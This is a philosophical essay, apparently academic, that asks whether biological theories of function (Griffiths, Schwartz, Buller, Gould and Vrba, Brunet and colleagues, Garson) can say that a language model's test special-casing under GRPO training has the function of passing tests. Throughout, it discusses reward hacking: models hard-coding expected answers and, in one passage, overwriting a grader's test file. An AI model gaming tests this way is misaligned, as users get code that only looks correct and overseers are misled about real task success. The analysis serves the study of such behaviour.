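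Both difficulties can arise in RL. As special-casing approaches 100% of attempts, groups whose attempts receive different rewards become rare, so recent selection weakens as reward establishes the habit more thoroughly. A case like the cold-prone feathers would arise if the trainer cut off every attempt above a certain length and scored it zero without running any tests. Special-casing programs are short, and might outlast longer attempts for that reason alone.

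Schwartz thinks the worst consequence of the Modern History view is that biologists could almost never be confident that an organ is a heart, because they almost never have the data to show that selection recently favoured hearts for pumping. Godfrey-Smith accepted that if traits persist largely through inertia, many claims about functions are false, and he thought any explanatory account of function must take such risks. Schwartz replies that requiring recent selection makes the risk much greater, because it is far rarer for a trait never to have been selected than not to have been selected recently.

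This part of the objection matters less for models, because a researcher with the training logs can count the groups in which cheats passed and other attempts failed, and can check whether the tests or a length limit caused the failures. But the researcher may also find that there was no recent selection. Later critics have strengthened the argument from absent variation, and doubt that every biological field needs selection to make sense of functions.

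### When every rollout cheats

Griffiths had partly anticipated the problem. His definition of a proximal selective explanation also covers selection that would have acted during the period if the mutation rate had not been lower than expected. He credits Neander with pointing out the need for this clause, which keeps a trait from losing its function merely because an expected mutation happened not to occur.

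The clause works well when lapses are absent by chance. If a model special-cases in 99% of rollouts and lapses in the rest, a training step of 256 rollouts has about an 8% chance of containing no lapses. Reward does nothing at such a step, but it would have acted on the two or three lapses expected on average. It would be odd if special-casing lost its function for that one step and regained it at the next.

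Suppose instead that lapses are so unlikely that nobody would expect one in the whole run. Their absence is then no accident, so the counterfactual clause doesn't apply. The habit may still have a function because of how the period is defined. When variants are this rare, regression would take much longer, so the significant period stretches further back. If special-casing spread from 1% under reward, the period can extend back to include that spread, and the habit keeps its function.

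If contaminated fine-tuning had made special-casing universal before RL began, however, extending the period would not help. RL never favoured special-casing over anything else, so on Griffiths's definition it did not give the habit a function, although every program earned full reward. (If the developers had filtered the fine-tuning examples by whether they passed the tests, as Khalifa and colleagues did, someone could argue that the filter supplied the missing selection.)

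The clause also fails when honest and special-casing programs all pass. The programs then vary a lot, but their variation does not affect reward, so more of it would not produce selection.

### Past selection and present usefulness

Schwartz's own proposal, which he calls the Continuing Usefulness account, separates the requirement of selection from the requirement of recency. On Schwartz's definition, a trait has the proper function F when

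- at some time, perhaps long ago, natural selection produced, modified or maintained the trait because doing F added to fitness, and
- doing F has recently made an important contribution to the survival and reproduction of the organisms that have it.

Vestiges fail the second condition. The eyes of naked mole rats, for example, helped their ancestors to see but have not done so recently. Feathers pass both conditions even if no bird with bad feathers has hatched for centuries. Millikan and Godfrey-Smith had questioned whether a trait can contribute to fitness when selection isn't maintaining it. Schwartz answers that "contribute" can have Cummins's sense, meaning that the trait plays a part in the organism's capacity to survive and reproduce. We can establish that without knowing whether any rivals lacked the trait.

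His evidence for past selection is the design of the trait. Feathers are strong for their weight and have microscopic hooks that link them into an airfoil, and it is hard to believe that selection for flight played no part in producing these features. A three-line program that returns 4, 8 and 25 offers no such evidence, but it doesn't need to, because selection that maintains a trait can meet Schwartz's first condition as well as selection that modifies it. A training log can show whether reward ever removed failing attempts in favour of special-casing.

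If reward spread special-casing early in a run and every rollout has cheated since, the habit easily meets the first condition and seems to meet the second. This means its function does not depend on how often lapses occur. Special-casing that was already universal when RL began has no function, as on Griffiths's view, because selection never favoured it.

### Contribution without selection

Buller would drop the requirement of selection. He prefers what he calls a weak theory to the strong theory, which covers most of the definitions above. On the weak theory, a trait has the function of producing an effect if earlier instances of the trait, by producing that effect, contributed to ancestors' fitness and so helped to reproduce the trait. The trait must be hereditary, but it need never have had a competing variant.

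The strong theory requires rival variants, and the philosopher Robert Brandon pointed out that they must also face a common environment, since otherwise differences in their success may come from the environments. If one person lifts a chair and another fails to lift an identical chair that is bolted to the floor, we can't tell who is stronger. GRPO largely meets this requirement because it compares attempts only with other attempts at the same task.

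Buller argues that the weak theory also accounts better for the parts of a trait. Selection may favour a complex organ over its variants even though they all share one component. There was then no selection for that component, but it should still have a function if the organ couldn't work without it. Similarly, if every attempt, honest or not, begins by reading the visible tests, training can't select for this step over its absence. Special-casing still depends on the step, and only the weak theory gives it a function.

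Even on the weak theory, a trait can have a function only if it can vary. A flying fish returns to the water because it has weight, but having weight isn't hereditary, since no gene could produce a weightless fish. A fish's particular weight can vary genetically, and could have the function of determining how long the fish glides. Special-casing meets this condition, because models can and do write other programs.

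Buller also argues that selection explains only how common a trait is in a population, never why an individual has it. An individual has the trait, he says, because of heredity and the trait's usefulness to ancestors. Garson agrees about what selection explains, but holds that biologists who attribute functions want to explain facts about populations, such as why zebras in general have stripes, rather than why one zebra does. With special-casing, we mostly need to explain a rate, such as sixty attempts out of a hundred, and Garson's answer seems better for that.

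The way GRPO works creates a more serious problem for the weak theory. An animal whose heart doesn't pump leaves no offspring, so pumping helps hearts to continue even if every heart pumps equally well. In GRPO, reward leaves the weights unchanged when all 16 attempts in a group pass, just as it does when all 16 fail. Passing therefore earned the reward but did nothing to preserve the habit. Special-casing contributed to fitness if fitness simply means reward, but Buller also requires the contribution to help reproduce the trait, and here it did not. Schwartz's second condition has the same problem if "survival" means the survival of the model's weights.

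Special-casing could meet the requirement in other ways. Methods that score attempts against a constant would still reinforce special-casing when every attempt passes. Developers may also abandon runs whose scores collapse and keep the versions that score well. Passing would then affect which weights developers keep, even when it made no difference within any group of attempts.

Brzović and Šustar defend a similar account for genetics. In *The function debate*, Šustar and Brzović (2014) argued that selection is an important basis for the functions of genes and proteins but not the only one. Their later argument concerns ENCODE, a large project whose publicity claimed that 80.4% of the human genome consists of functional elements. Many critics thought this counted any biochemical activity as a function. Brzović and Šustar more strictly require an element to contribute to the fitness of the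 organism and its ancestors, but they do not require that it was selected for. According to *The Function Wars Part VII* (2020), a review on the biology blog Sandwalk, they take conservation of a DNA sequence to be the best sign of function and allow that the sequence may have arisen by neutral processes.

Their account suits what geneticists can find out. When a sequence has stayed the same in many species, geneticists can reasonably infer that changes to it were harmful, but it is much harder to show what selection, if any, first built it. An outside researcher who has several saved versions of a model but no access to its pretraining text is in a similar position. But conservation is weaker evidence in a model, because a habit can stay the same through a thousand updates if none of them affects it. DNA mutates all the time, so if a sequence stays the same for millions of years, selection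 has probably protected it.

Brunet, Doolittle and Bielawski (2021), in *The role of purifying selection in the origin and maintenance of complex function*, restate the weak account as requiring present and past purifying selection, and reject it as too permissive because it leaves out a trait's origin. Their restatement is stricter than the wording they quote from Brzović and Šustar, which refers to a contribution to fitness. Purifying selection requires variants to remove, but a trait can contribute to fitness without them. A habit that every rollout shares might therefore have a function under the original wording but not under the restatement.

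The table below gives the verdicts on whether special-casing has the function of passing tests, for each of the five ways it can survive RL.

| Route of survival | Recent selection required | Past selection and recent usefulness required | Contribution to fitness required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread from rarity | Yes, if recent | Yes, while it remains useful | Yes |
| Removal of lapses | Yes, if recent | Yes, while it remains useful | Yes |
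| Absence of variation | Only if lapses were missing by luck or the period includes earlier selection | Only if reward favoured it earlier and passing still helps the model survive | Only if passing helps the model survive |
| Carriage | No | No | No |
| Retention by the KL penalty | No, unless rewarded recently | No, unless rewarded recently | No, unless rewarded earlier |

If a program would pass its tests without its special-casing lines, those lines contribute nothing to passing. They are only carried along with the code that makes the program pass, so even on the most generous account, helping it pass is not their function.

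### When the function would lapse

Suppose the developers close the loophole with hidden tests and continue RL. On Schwartz's account, special-casing loses its function when its last useful performances are no longer recent, but he doesn't define "recently". Griffiths's significant period gives a more definite answer. If the model often solves the tasks honestly, special-casing should fade within a few steps, and any that remains after that is a vestige. On tasks the model cannot solve, every attempt fails the hidden tests, so the updates stop and special-casing may keep its function indefinitely. Buller's wording sets no time limit, so the function would never lapse without a further condition. Brzović and Šustar avoid this by also requiring a contribution to the present organism's fitness.

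Capraru, in *Teleological functional explanations*, questions whether Griffiths's period is the right measure. A low mutation rate slows regression, as does a large population if only random drift can remove the trait, but neither seems relevant to whether a trait still has its function. A useless trait may also persist because its gene is linked to a useful one. Similarly, it would be odd if special-casing in RL kept its function longer because the developers had made the model's sampling less varied.

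Capraru proposes that a trait keeps a function for as long as its past performances still help to explain why present instances exist. This relevance comes in degrees, and nearer causes count for more. In the model whose reference the developers reset before they added hidden tests, special-casing no longer passes, but the KL penalty holds it at 12% of attempts instead of 1% because it used to pass. The earlier reward explains most of that rate, so on Capraru's proposal the habit could keep some of its function for a while. On Griffiths's definition, it would become a vestige once the significant period had ended.

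Deployment without reward differs because the weights usually stop changing. Recency is better measured in updates than in calendar time, by which special-casing would lose its function after some months of use even though the model hadn't changed. Griffiths wants traits to keep functions they temporarily can't perform, so that functions don't fluctuate with every change in the environment. For example, a caged bird's wings are still for flying. In a deployed model with fixed weights, no variants arise and no regression can occur, so the significant period still reaches back to the rewarded updates. On Capraru's proposal, those updates also remain the nearest relevant causes. Special-casing would therefore keep its function even for a user who runs no tests, and could lose it only after further training in which it earned no reward.

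## The view that origin decides

On most of the accounts above, a trait can get a function from selection that did nothing to build it. Some biologists and philosophers think this confuses how a trait arose with what it is good for now. If they are right, special-casing may not have the function of passing tests, even if it earns reward and reward keeps it common.

### Functions and effects

Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, pointed out that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that natural selection built for the job they now do and for any feature that now helps its owner survive and reproduce, however it arose. They kept the word for the first sense and coined "exaptation" for useful features that selection did not build for their present use. In their terminology, adaptations have functions and exaptations have only effects.

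| How the trait arose | Term for the trait | Term for its use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection built it for its present use | Adaptation | Function | Lysozyme, an enzyme in nasal mucus that kills bacteria |
| Selection built it for another use | Exaptation | Effect | A heron's wings, when it uses them to shade the water |
| Selection did not build it | Exaptation | Effect | The gaps between a baby's skull bones, which ease birth |

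In the last example, Darwin inferred that the gaps in young mammals' skulls come from the way skulls grow, because young birds and reptiles have the same gaps and only need to break out of an egg. The gaps may be indispensable to mammals, but on this taxonomy easing birth is still not their function.

The heron is an African species that stretches its wings forward over shallow water, and the shade helps it see fish. Its wings seem no different from those of closely related species that don't hunt this way, so they are an exaptation for shading. But the posture appears to have a genetic basis, and Gould and Vrba count the changes in nerve and muscle behind it as adaptations for fishing. A single behaviour can therefore combine exapted and adapted parts.

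Gould and Vrba's best support for the distinction is an example of a mistake that biologists made without it. Female spotted hyenas have genitals that look almost exactly like a male's, and hyenas inspect each other's genitals when they meet. Hans Kruuk, the leading expert on the species, could think of no other purpose for the female organs and inferred that they had evolved for these meetings. Gould and Vrba suggested that the organs were a by-product of male hormones, which may also make the females large and dominant. Nobody published a test of whether females had high levels of these hormones until 1979, when Racey and Skinner found as much in the blood of females as of males. In the two related species they compared, whose females are not dominant, females had much less than males. Gould and Vrba acknowledged that this doesn't prove the organs are a by-product, but they complained that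 an evident use had stopped people from asking about the origin.

When a model earns reward by special-casing during an RL run, an observer could easily make Kruuk's mistake and conclude that reward must have produced the habit.

### The argument from special creation

Brunet and colleagues object to definitions of function that require only that selection maintain a trait. On their strong definition, a trait has the function of doing E if and only if it originated by positive selection for E and is still under positive or purifying selection for E. The weak definition described above requires only present and past purifying selection for E. Every strong function is also a weak one, but the reverse is not true.

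Their case against the weak definition goes roughly as follows.

1. The main task of evolutionary theory is to explain adaptive complexity. John Maynard Smith described this in 1969 as explaining the facts that the theologian William Paley had used as evidence for a Creator.
2. Darwinists explain such complexity by repeated positive selection, in which one slightly better variant after another spreads through a population.
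3. A concept of function should serve this task, so to call something a trait's function should commit us to a claim about how the trait came about.
4. Purifying selection involves no such commitment. Someone who believes that God created eyes can agree that blind animals leave fewer offspring, and that this has been so ever since the creation.
5. A definition that requires only purifying selection therefore leaves adaptive complexity unexplained, and is too permissive.

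The fourth premise is clearly true but is a weak objection by itself, since creationists can also accept the usual definition of a mammal. The argument depends on the third premise, which Brunet and colleagues themselves limit by allowing that biomedical researchers can mostly do without historical concepts of function. Philosophers who think maintenance is enough can reply that "why is this trait still here?" is also a question about evolution, and that purifying selection is the answer.

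Special creation is common with language models. An experimenter can fine-tune a model on contaminated examples until it special-cases in 95% of its attempts, then use RL to eliminate the attempts where it doesn't. The experimenter created the habit, and reward only maintains it. If we say that both this habit and one that reward spread from 1% of attempts have the function of passing tests, we hide a difference that matters to anyone deciding which stage of training to change. This is the best reason to take the view seriously for models, but it is weaker when training records exist, because then nobody has to infer the origin from the function.

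### How a useless interaction becomes indispensable

Brunet and colleagues' second reason for rejecting the weak definition, after creationism, is that selection can maintain complex traits that never improved anything. Their model has two proteins, A and B, whose genes are not linked.

At first, proteins A and B bind to each other by chance. Each is stable alone, so the binding makes no difference to the organism. But each protein now stabilizes the other, so a mutation that would have made A unstable alone does no harm while A is bound to B. Such mutations can spread by chance in both genes. After several of them, neither protein is stable alone. An organism that loses either one is worse off, so purifying selection now maintains the binding.

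The binding never made an organism fitter than its ancestors. Losing both proteins at once might even improve fitness slightly, because the organism would no longer have to maintain them. But this would take two separate deletions, and selection opposes each of them. Biologists call this process constructive neutral evolution. The binding has the function of stabilising the proteins on the weak definition, but it has no function on the strong definition because it did not originate by positive selection.

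The same thing could happen to a cheat. In the earlier example, a correct prime counter sits below three unnecessary lines that return the known answers. While those lines are there, the tests never reach the counter, so nothing penalises a change in the weights that makes the counter worse. It could drift until it wrongly counts 1 as a prime. If 15 of 16 attempts then include the three lines and one omits them, that one fails and GRPO strongly penalises it. Before the counter got worse, omitting the lines would not have affected the reward.

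Reward now maintains lines of code that never raised the pass rate above what it was without them. If the lines and the bug were removed together, the program would pass just as well and would also be of some use to the user. But an attempt that removes only the lines fails, and one that fixes only the bug gets no extra reward.

Whether the lines have a function at this point is a fair test of the two definitions. They help the program pass, as deleting them would quickly show. "They are there because they help it pass" is also true, if it means that they would otherwise have begun to disappear. But the sentence wrongly suggests that the model gained something by acquiring them. Brunet and colleagues worry about this suggestion because, in their view, many molecular biologists still assume that selection designed whatever it preserves.

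### Mixed histories

Most complex traits have several parts with different histories. Brunet and colleagues sort these histories into three kinds. In adaptation, selection favoured the part for its present use. In exaptation, selection had favoured it for another use, and in preaptation for nothing at all. (Gould and Vrba call both of the latter exaptation, and use "preaptation" for a feature that has not yet acquired its later use.)

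They then place each trait in a triangle whose corners stand for pure adaptation, pure exaptation and pure preaptation. A trait's position shows its proportions of the three, which add up to one, so a trait with equal shares lies in the centre. Purifying selection now maintains every trait in the triangle, so the weak definition would not distinguish between them. The triangle is meant to show the differences that this definition leaves out.

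Syncytins, proteins that mammals need to form a placenta, lie close to the exaptation corner. They come from retroviruses, which copy their genes into the DNA of their hosts. Between 8% and 10% of the human and mouse genomes consists of such viral genes, most of them now broken. One viral gene makes an envelope protein that can fuse membranes and suppress the immune system. Mammals came to use membrane fusion to build the placenta and immune suppression to stop the mother's body from rejecting the embryo. Primates, rodents, rabbits and carnivores each acquired such genes separately. Syncytins are not quite at the corner because selection then refined the proteins in each group.

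The original selection favoured viruses, not mammals. Brunet and colleagues suggest a second triangle for selection at that level. A cheating disposition may have a similar history if pretraining favoured it for predicting text accurately and RL keeps it by a different standard.

For one trait, they can say exactly how much is preaptation and how much is adaptation. In Old World monkeys and apes, a protein called EDN digests the RNA of certain viruses, and its strength depends on two amino acids that work together. When researchers rebuilt the ancestral protein, making one of the two changes alone reduced its activity by 46%, and making only the other reduced it by 21%. Whichever came first, selection for fighting viruses can't have favoured it, so it presumably spread by chance. Selection could then favour the second. The pair is therefore half preaptation and half adaptation.

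The spliceosome, the large molecular machine that cuts unwanted stretches out of RNA messages in animals, plants and fungi, lies near the preaptation corner. It has more components than the ribosome, which builds proteins. It seems to have evolved from stretches of RNA that cut themselves out, and it appears to be no faster or more accurate than they were. Brunet and colleagues think much of it arose as in the two-protein model. In their account, proteins that happened to bind to the RNA made otherwise harmful mutations harmless, and cells came to depend on those proteins. They admit that this is partly speculation, and that comparing it with every adaptive explanation would be an enormous task.

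The triangle would be hard to use on a language model. For genes, Brunet and colleagues propose counting the DNA positions that each process fixed. A model has nothing obvious to count, because the weights that produce special-casing also do many other things.

### One process at different times

Brunet and colleagues admit that positive and purifying selection differ only in their history. If variant A is fitter than variant B, selection for A and selection against B are the same change in the population. We call it positive selection if A is the newcomer and purifying selection if B is. In a population with 99% A and 1% B, A may be a newcomer that has almost finished spreading, or B may be a newcomer that is about to vanish. We cannot tell which from the frequencies and the difference in fitness.

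The GRPO update has the same symmetry, as Bay and Yearick's identity showed. Under the strong definition, two models with identical weights, rewards and updates can therefore get different verdicts. This does not refute the view that origin decides, because its supporters never said that the two kinds of selection were different forces.

This view also makes it hard to date a trait's origin. In a finite population, slightly harmful mutations sometimes spread by chance, and positive selection later repairs the damage, so maintenance over a long period includes episodes of positive selection. Suppose contaminated fine-tuning makes special-casing nearly universal, later training on other tasks reduces it to 5% of attempts, and RL brings it back to 95%. The RL run alone looks like a rare habit spreading because it passes tests, but in the context of the whole history it looks like a repair. Brunet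 and colleagues would presumably prefer the longer view, but they don't specify how long a trait must have been rare before its return counts as a new origin. Defenders of recent selection have much the same trouble specifying how recent the selection must be.

### Is the cheat an exaptation or a preaptation?

We can assume for now that pretraining, which adjusts the weights to predict text better, is a kind of selection. (If it isn't, selection produced nothing in pretraining, and every useful habit learned there is a preaptation.) On that assumption, special-casing could have arisen in two ways.

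Pretraining text includes programs that special-case particular test inputs. If the model acquired the habit of special-casing because producing such programs helped it predict this text, then passing tests is a new use for the habit. That would make the habit an exaptation, like syncytin, a viral protein that mammals now use to form the placenta. On the view that origin decides, the habit's function would be to predict a certain kind of text. Passing tests would be a useful effect but not a function, just as the sound of a heartbeat is useful to a doctor but is not the heart's function.

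Pretraining may instead have favoured something more general, such as machinery for copying values that appeared earlier in a document. A model with this machinery will sometimes copy the three answers when asked for a program that satisfies three tests, though pretraining never favoured this tendency. The copying machinery is then an exaptation and the tendency to cheat is a preaptation. Gould and Richard Lewontin called such by-products spandrels, after the roughly triangular spaces that inevitably appear when a builder sets a dome on arches. In *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype*, Gould describes them as necessary consequences of another design decision.

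Experimenters could distinguish between these histories by pretraining two otherwise identical models, one on the full text and one on the same text with all special-casing programs removed. If only the model trained on the full text special-cased, the habit would depend on those programs, and the case for exaptation would be strong. If both models special-cased equally often, the habit would be a by-product of something more general, unless the filter had missed too many examples. Finding such programs in the pretraining text would not be enough to decide between the histories, since a model could have been trained on them and still have acquired the habit from something else.

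An easier test would be to find the parts of a finished model that produce special-casing, disable them, and check whether the model gets worse specifically at predicting programs with hard-coded answers. But this would show only what those parts do now, and inferring their origin from it would repeat Kruuk's mistake. Versions of the model saved during pretraining would help, because they would show whether the tendency to special-case appeared as the model learned to predict such programs.

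The kind of text matters too. A forum post that warns against hard-coding may teach a model how it works without rewarding the model for producing a hard-coded program. Pretraining would then have favoured the knowledge, and the disposition would be a by-product. A realistic history probably includes both text that rewarded the disposition and text that rewarded only the knowledge, so it would lie on the side of the triangle between exaptation and preaptation.

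Gould and Vrba would deny the habit a function either way, but it is less clear that Brunet and colleagues should. They use "selective origin" to mean the spread of one or more beneficial mutations through a population. Selection never produces the first copy of a mutation. The second amino acid change in EDN also began as an accident, yet they count it wholly as adaptation because selection spread it. Suppose pretraining leaves a model special-casing in 1% of its attempts and reward raises this to 60%. Pretraining then corresponds to mutation, and reward has spread the habit because it passes tests. This looks like a selective origin, so under the strong definition the habit seems to have the function of passing tests. It clearly lacks that function under the definition only if earlier training had already made it common.

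Gould and Vrba come close to this thought when they compare the pool of unselected features to mutation, as raw material for further selection, but they still call a feature from that pool an exaptation once it becomes useful. The best defence of their verdict is that a mutation is usually a small part of the trait that selection eventually assembles, whereas a cheat can be complete before selection begins. This is reasonable for elaborate exploits. If a model finds the test file, works out how the grader reads it and overwrites the right line, the main thing to explain is how these steps fit together, and reward doesn't explain that if it only made the sequence more frequent. A program that returns 4, 8 and 25 has hardly any structure to explain. The main thing to explain about such a simple trick is how often the model uses it, and reward explains most of that.

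### Did every adaptation begin as something else?

Critics of the term "exaptation" say that it applies to every adaptation. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in 1995 that every adaptation, if we go back far enough, developed from structures that had "some other use or no use at all" (quoted in Live Science's *Exaptation*). If feathers are exaptations for flight because they once kept animals warm, then wings are also exaptations because they were once front legs.

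Mayer (2015), in *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form*, makes the same complaint, using penguins as the example. Their flippers evolved from wings, but the bones are solid, flattened and sharp-edged, which helps in diving. Mayer calls this sequential adaptation, in which selection modifies a structure for one use after another. On this view, later modification gives a trait a new function, and the old use is just part of its history. Sterelny and Griffiths go further and don't require modification. They count a trait as an adaptation for every purpose that helps to explain why it still exists, and find the contrast with exaptation useful only for recording the order of events.

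Mayer also accuses users of the term "exaptation" of treating traits as wholes without a history. This is unfair to Gould and Vrba, who expected most complex features to mix exaptation and adaptation. They wrote that a structure with a new use will rarely be perfect for it, and that selection will then produce secondary adaptations. For example, the basic design of feathers is an exaptation for flight, and the later improvements are adaptations for it. They thought the two could be told apart in principle. This largely answers Dennett too, because selection can still have contributed something new for an adaptation's present use even though every adaptation has ancestors with other uses.

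Elisabeth Lloyd and Gould defended the original terms in a 2017 paper, published after Gould's death. They objected that evolutionary psychologists and students of animal behaviour had changed the meaning of "exaptation" by treating it as a version of adaptation, with a designed function of its own. The word originally meant only that a trait is useful and that selection did not build it for that use. This meaning keeps exaptation distinct from adaptation, but it doesn't answer Sterelny and Griffiths, who can accept that exaptations exist and still ask why selection that preserves a trait counts for less than selection that shapes it.

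Larson, Stephens and colleagues, in *Exapting Exaptation*, raise the more practical difficulty that biologists often can't say when a trait became an exaptation, because most traits are under several selection pressures at once and the balance between them shifts gradually. They report that use of the term had been declining relative to "adaptation" in evolutionary biology articles since 1997. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution*, by contrast, describes the concept as part of normal textbook biology. Larson and colleagues would keep the word for cases in which someone deliberately gives a trait a new use, as when engineers turned radar technology into microwave ovens. On their usage, a developer who trains a text predictor to write software would be exapting its abilities, but cheating that spreads because the tests have a loophole would be an adaptation, since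 nobody intended it.

In a 1993 book chapter, Millikan argued that if a trait now serves a different function from its original one, selection has probably favoured it more recently for the new one. She also suggested that exaptations could have proper functions. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan (2021) withdraws the second suggestion as a mistake that would confuse separate issues, but she still objects to the view that a trait remains an exaptation no matter how long selection has preserved and adapted it for its new use.

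She now reserves the term "exaptation" for a trait that helps another trait perform its function without having been selected to do so. Some birds line their nests with down from their own breasts, and these species may have grown thicker down as a result. But if thicker down spread because it kept the plucked parent warm, warming the parent is its only proper function, and it is an exaptation for warming the chicks. A trait can therefore change as a result of a new use without gaining a new function, if selection acted through the old one.

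In special-casing, this version of the distinction separates the disposition to cheat from the abilities it relies on. To write a cheating program, the model must be able to read the tests, copy numbers and write valid code. If reward never favoured these abilities over rivals for their help in cheating, they are exaptations for it, like the heron's wings. The disposition to use them to cheat is more like the heron's posture. Reward can favour it over other ways of responding to the same task. If it does so because the cheats pass, then on Millikan's general account the disposition has a function of its own, even if its first instances came from pretraining text. On Gould and Vrba's stricter view, reward would also have to reshape the disposition for its new use, and experiments can look for such reshaping.

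## Whether reinforcement learning can confer functions at all

Reward can give special-casing a selected-effect function only if rewarding a model is a form of selection. Natural selection works on populations of organisms that reproduce, whereas a model in training is a single set of weights with no offspring. Someone could therefore accept the selected-effect account of hearts and still deny that RL gives functions to anything, including dispositions that were learned in pretraining and that RL only maintains.

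### Retention without reproduction

Garson argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that a trait can gain a function without leaving copies of itself. On this theory, a trait's function is whatever activity helped it out-reproduce or outlast rival traits in the same population.

Garson's main example is competition between synapses, the connections between nerve cells or between a nerve cell and a muscle. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre. About two weeks later, one connection has displaced the rest. Experiments on kittens in the 1960s showed how to distinguish such competition from disuse. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most cells in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone would weaken the connections from both eyes when both are covered, but the cells of kittens raised that way go on responding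 to either eye. A synapse from a covered eye is apparently lost only when a more active one replaces it.

Philosophers accept natural selection as a source of functions because it explains why a trait is there, separates functions from lucky accidents and allows for malfunction. The argument for Garson's theory is that competition between synapses does all of this too, so it should also count as a source of functions. The winning synapse existed before the competition began, and it gains a function because the brain keeps it. If Garson is right, RL doesn't have to build a habit to give it a function.

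Many philosophers already thought that trial-and-error learning creates functions, as when an animal tries several behaviours and repeats the one that brings food. They usually described the successful behaviour as being copied, but Garson finds it more natural to say that the animal retains one disposition over others. This also describes RL well. But Garson thinks some kinds of strengthening create no new function and at most amplify an existing one. Under Hebb's rule, for example, a connection between two nerve cells grows stronger when one often activates the other, whether or not any other connection loses out. It therefore matters whether special-casing gains at the expense of a rival disposition.

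### Rocks on a beach

Critics have argued that retention alone can't create functions, using the example of rocks worn down by waves. Soft rocks wear away faster than hard ones, so eventually only hard rocks remain. Yet few people would say that a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion, or that a rock has malfunctioned if it crumbles.

Garson first replied that the rocks don't form a population, because the erosion of one makes no difference to the others. Neander then suggested a pile in which the harder rocks grind down the softer ones. Garson answered that members of a population must affect many other members, and measured this by "linkage", the share of possible pairs that interact. In a pyramid of ten rocks where only neighbours touch, 18 of the 45 possible pairs interact, which gives a linkage of 0.4. Peter Schulte and Brandon Conley responded with rocks that collide more freely,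 Schulte in a rockfall and Conley in a rock tumbler left running for a long time.

Garson has since conceded that linkage doesn't solve the problem and has amended the theory to require that members of a population affect one another's prospects by using common resources, as two mice do when they run for the same food pellet. Rocks in a tumbler don't meet this requirement, because they damage each other without using up anything the others need.

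In *Function, persistence, and selection*, Bourrat (2021) had already rejected any such restriction as arbitrary. Biologists disagree about what a population is, and the simplest models of natural selection leave out interaction. In Richard Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster. Selection favours the faster strain although neither affects the other. Bourrat would accept that the hardness of rocks has the function of resisting erosion, but calls this function uninteresting because sorting rocks can't build complex adaptations as natural selection does.

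Garson replies that if a population is just whatever lives in a region, the investigator chooses its boundaries, and functions shouldn't depend on anyone's choices. This is a reason to want an objective criterion, but not necessarily the one about resources. Lewontin's bacteria still look like a counterexample, because under the amended definition, whatever makes one strain divide faster seems to have no function, at least until the broth runs short.

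### Sixteen attempts as a population

A group of rollouts in GRPO meets Garson's conditions surprisingly well. Every rollout's score affects the group mean, so in a group of 16 all 120 pairs interact and the linkage is 1. The rollouts also share something like a limited resource, since credit depends on doing better than the rest of the group. If only one of the 16 passes, its advantage is 3.87, but if a second also passes, the first one's advantage falls to 2.65.

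The linkage is much lower for a whole training step. If a step has 16 groups of 16 rollouts, only 1,920 of the 32,640 possible pairs share a group, so the linkage is about 0.06, well below that of the pile of rocks. Garson faced the same objection about the brain, because one region of the hippocampus has a linkage of only about 0.08 on a rough estimate. He answered that the relevant population is the much smaller set of synapses competing for the same target. For RL, the corresponding population would be the attempts at one task.

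GRPO also behaves like the kittens' visual cortex. When every attempt in a group fails, the reward leaves the weights unchanged, just as covering both eyes leaves the balance between them unchanged. A failed attempt becomes less likely only when another attempt in its group passes. Rocks on a beach are different, because soft ones would erode even if there were no hard ones.

Some RL methods instead score each attempt against a constant. This can make failures less likely even when nothing passes, which is closer to erosion. Some competition remains, because the probabilities of all possible programs must sum to one, so when one falls, others rise. But the same is true of the shares of hard and soft rocks on a beach, which are not a population in Garson's sense, so a fixed total can't be enough to make a population. It would be odd if special-casing gained a function under one scoring rule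 but not under another that made it equally common. Bourrat's view avoids this result because it does not require competition.

The disagreement between Garson and Bourrat over whether functions require a population therefore threatens functions from RL less than it first appears, because GRPO seems to supply a population if one is required. Tim Lewens poses a more serious challenge. He thinks that no principled line separates sorted rocks from selected organs, and concludes that we should take talk of functions less seriously in both cases. On his view, "the model special-cases in order to pass the tests" could still be a convenient summary of the model's history, but the corresponding sentence about rocks could be an equally convenient summary of theirs.

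### What reward retains

Rollouts compete, but training soon discards them. This needn't stop reinforcement learning from conferring functions, because individual zebras also die while their stripes spread through their descendants. The nearest equivalent of stripes is a type of behaviour, such as special-casing. When special-casing programs pass, the update makes similar programs more likely, so later ones exist partly because earlier ones passed. Behaviour types are therefore the best candidates for what reward retains, but an observer has to decide which programs belong to the same type. This is awkward for Garson, who wants functions to be independent of observers.

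Patterns of weights might seem more objective, but it is unclear which of them are rivals, because they overlap and the same weights contribute to many behaviours. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes a network's random initial weights as an abundant supply of variation. Training then amplifies the patterns that reduce error and diminishes the others. In RL on a pretrained model, the initial supply would be the patterns left by pretraining, including any that produce cheating.

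Another option is to treat the whole set of weights as a single system that changes. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur 2026) argues that selection needs no population, just as someone can select a radio station with only one radio. A system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary randomly, some states last longer than others, and each state's persistence is similar to that of recent states. Arthur counts ordinary neural-network training as an example. Training calculates which direction reduces error, so the changes aren't purely random, but Arthur thinks including such biased searches does little harm and compares them to selective breeding.

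For GRPO, the persistence of the whole set of weights is a poor measure of success. A model that always fails a task would count as being as well adapted as one that always succeeds, since the weights don't change in either case. Persistence is a better measure for behaviours that compete within a group.

Arthur also distinguishes cumulative selection from a sieve, which only filters what it is given. Cumulative selection can find things that random search can't. At one guess a second, guessing a particular sequence of 23 letters all at once would take about 10<sup>25</sup> years, but keeping each correct letter reduces this to about ten minutes. An RL run isn't a sieve overall, because the model keeps producing new attempts. But if pretraining has already supplied a complete three-line cheat, reward only has to filter it from the alternatives. In that case cumulative selection didn't shape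 the cheat, although reward may largely explain how often the model uses it.

Bourrat might therefore call the function of such a cheat real but weak. Bourrat suggests that functions come in degrees, which we might measure by how much change selection caused over a given period. This measure creates a difficulty for habits that are already common. In a standard model, a trait with share $p$ and a small advantage $s$ spreads at the rate $sp(1-p)$, which is about 25 times slower at 99% than at 50%. A nearly universal habit would have almost no function if measured over the last few updates, and so would a heart if measured over the last few generations. To avoid this, the period would have to include the habit's spread, or the measure would have to count the changes that selection prevented.

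### Recruiting a state that already exists

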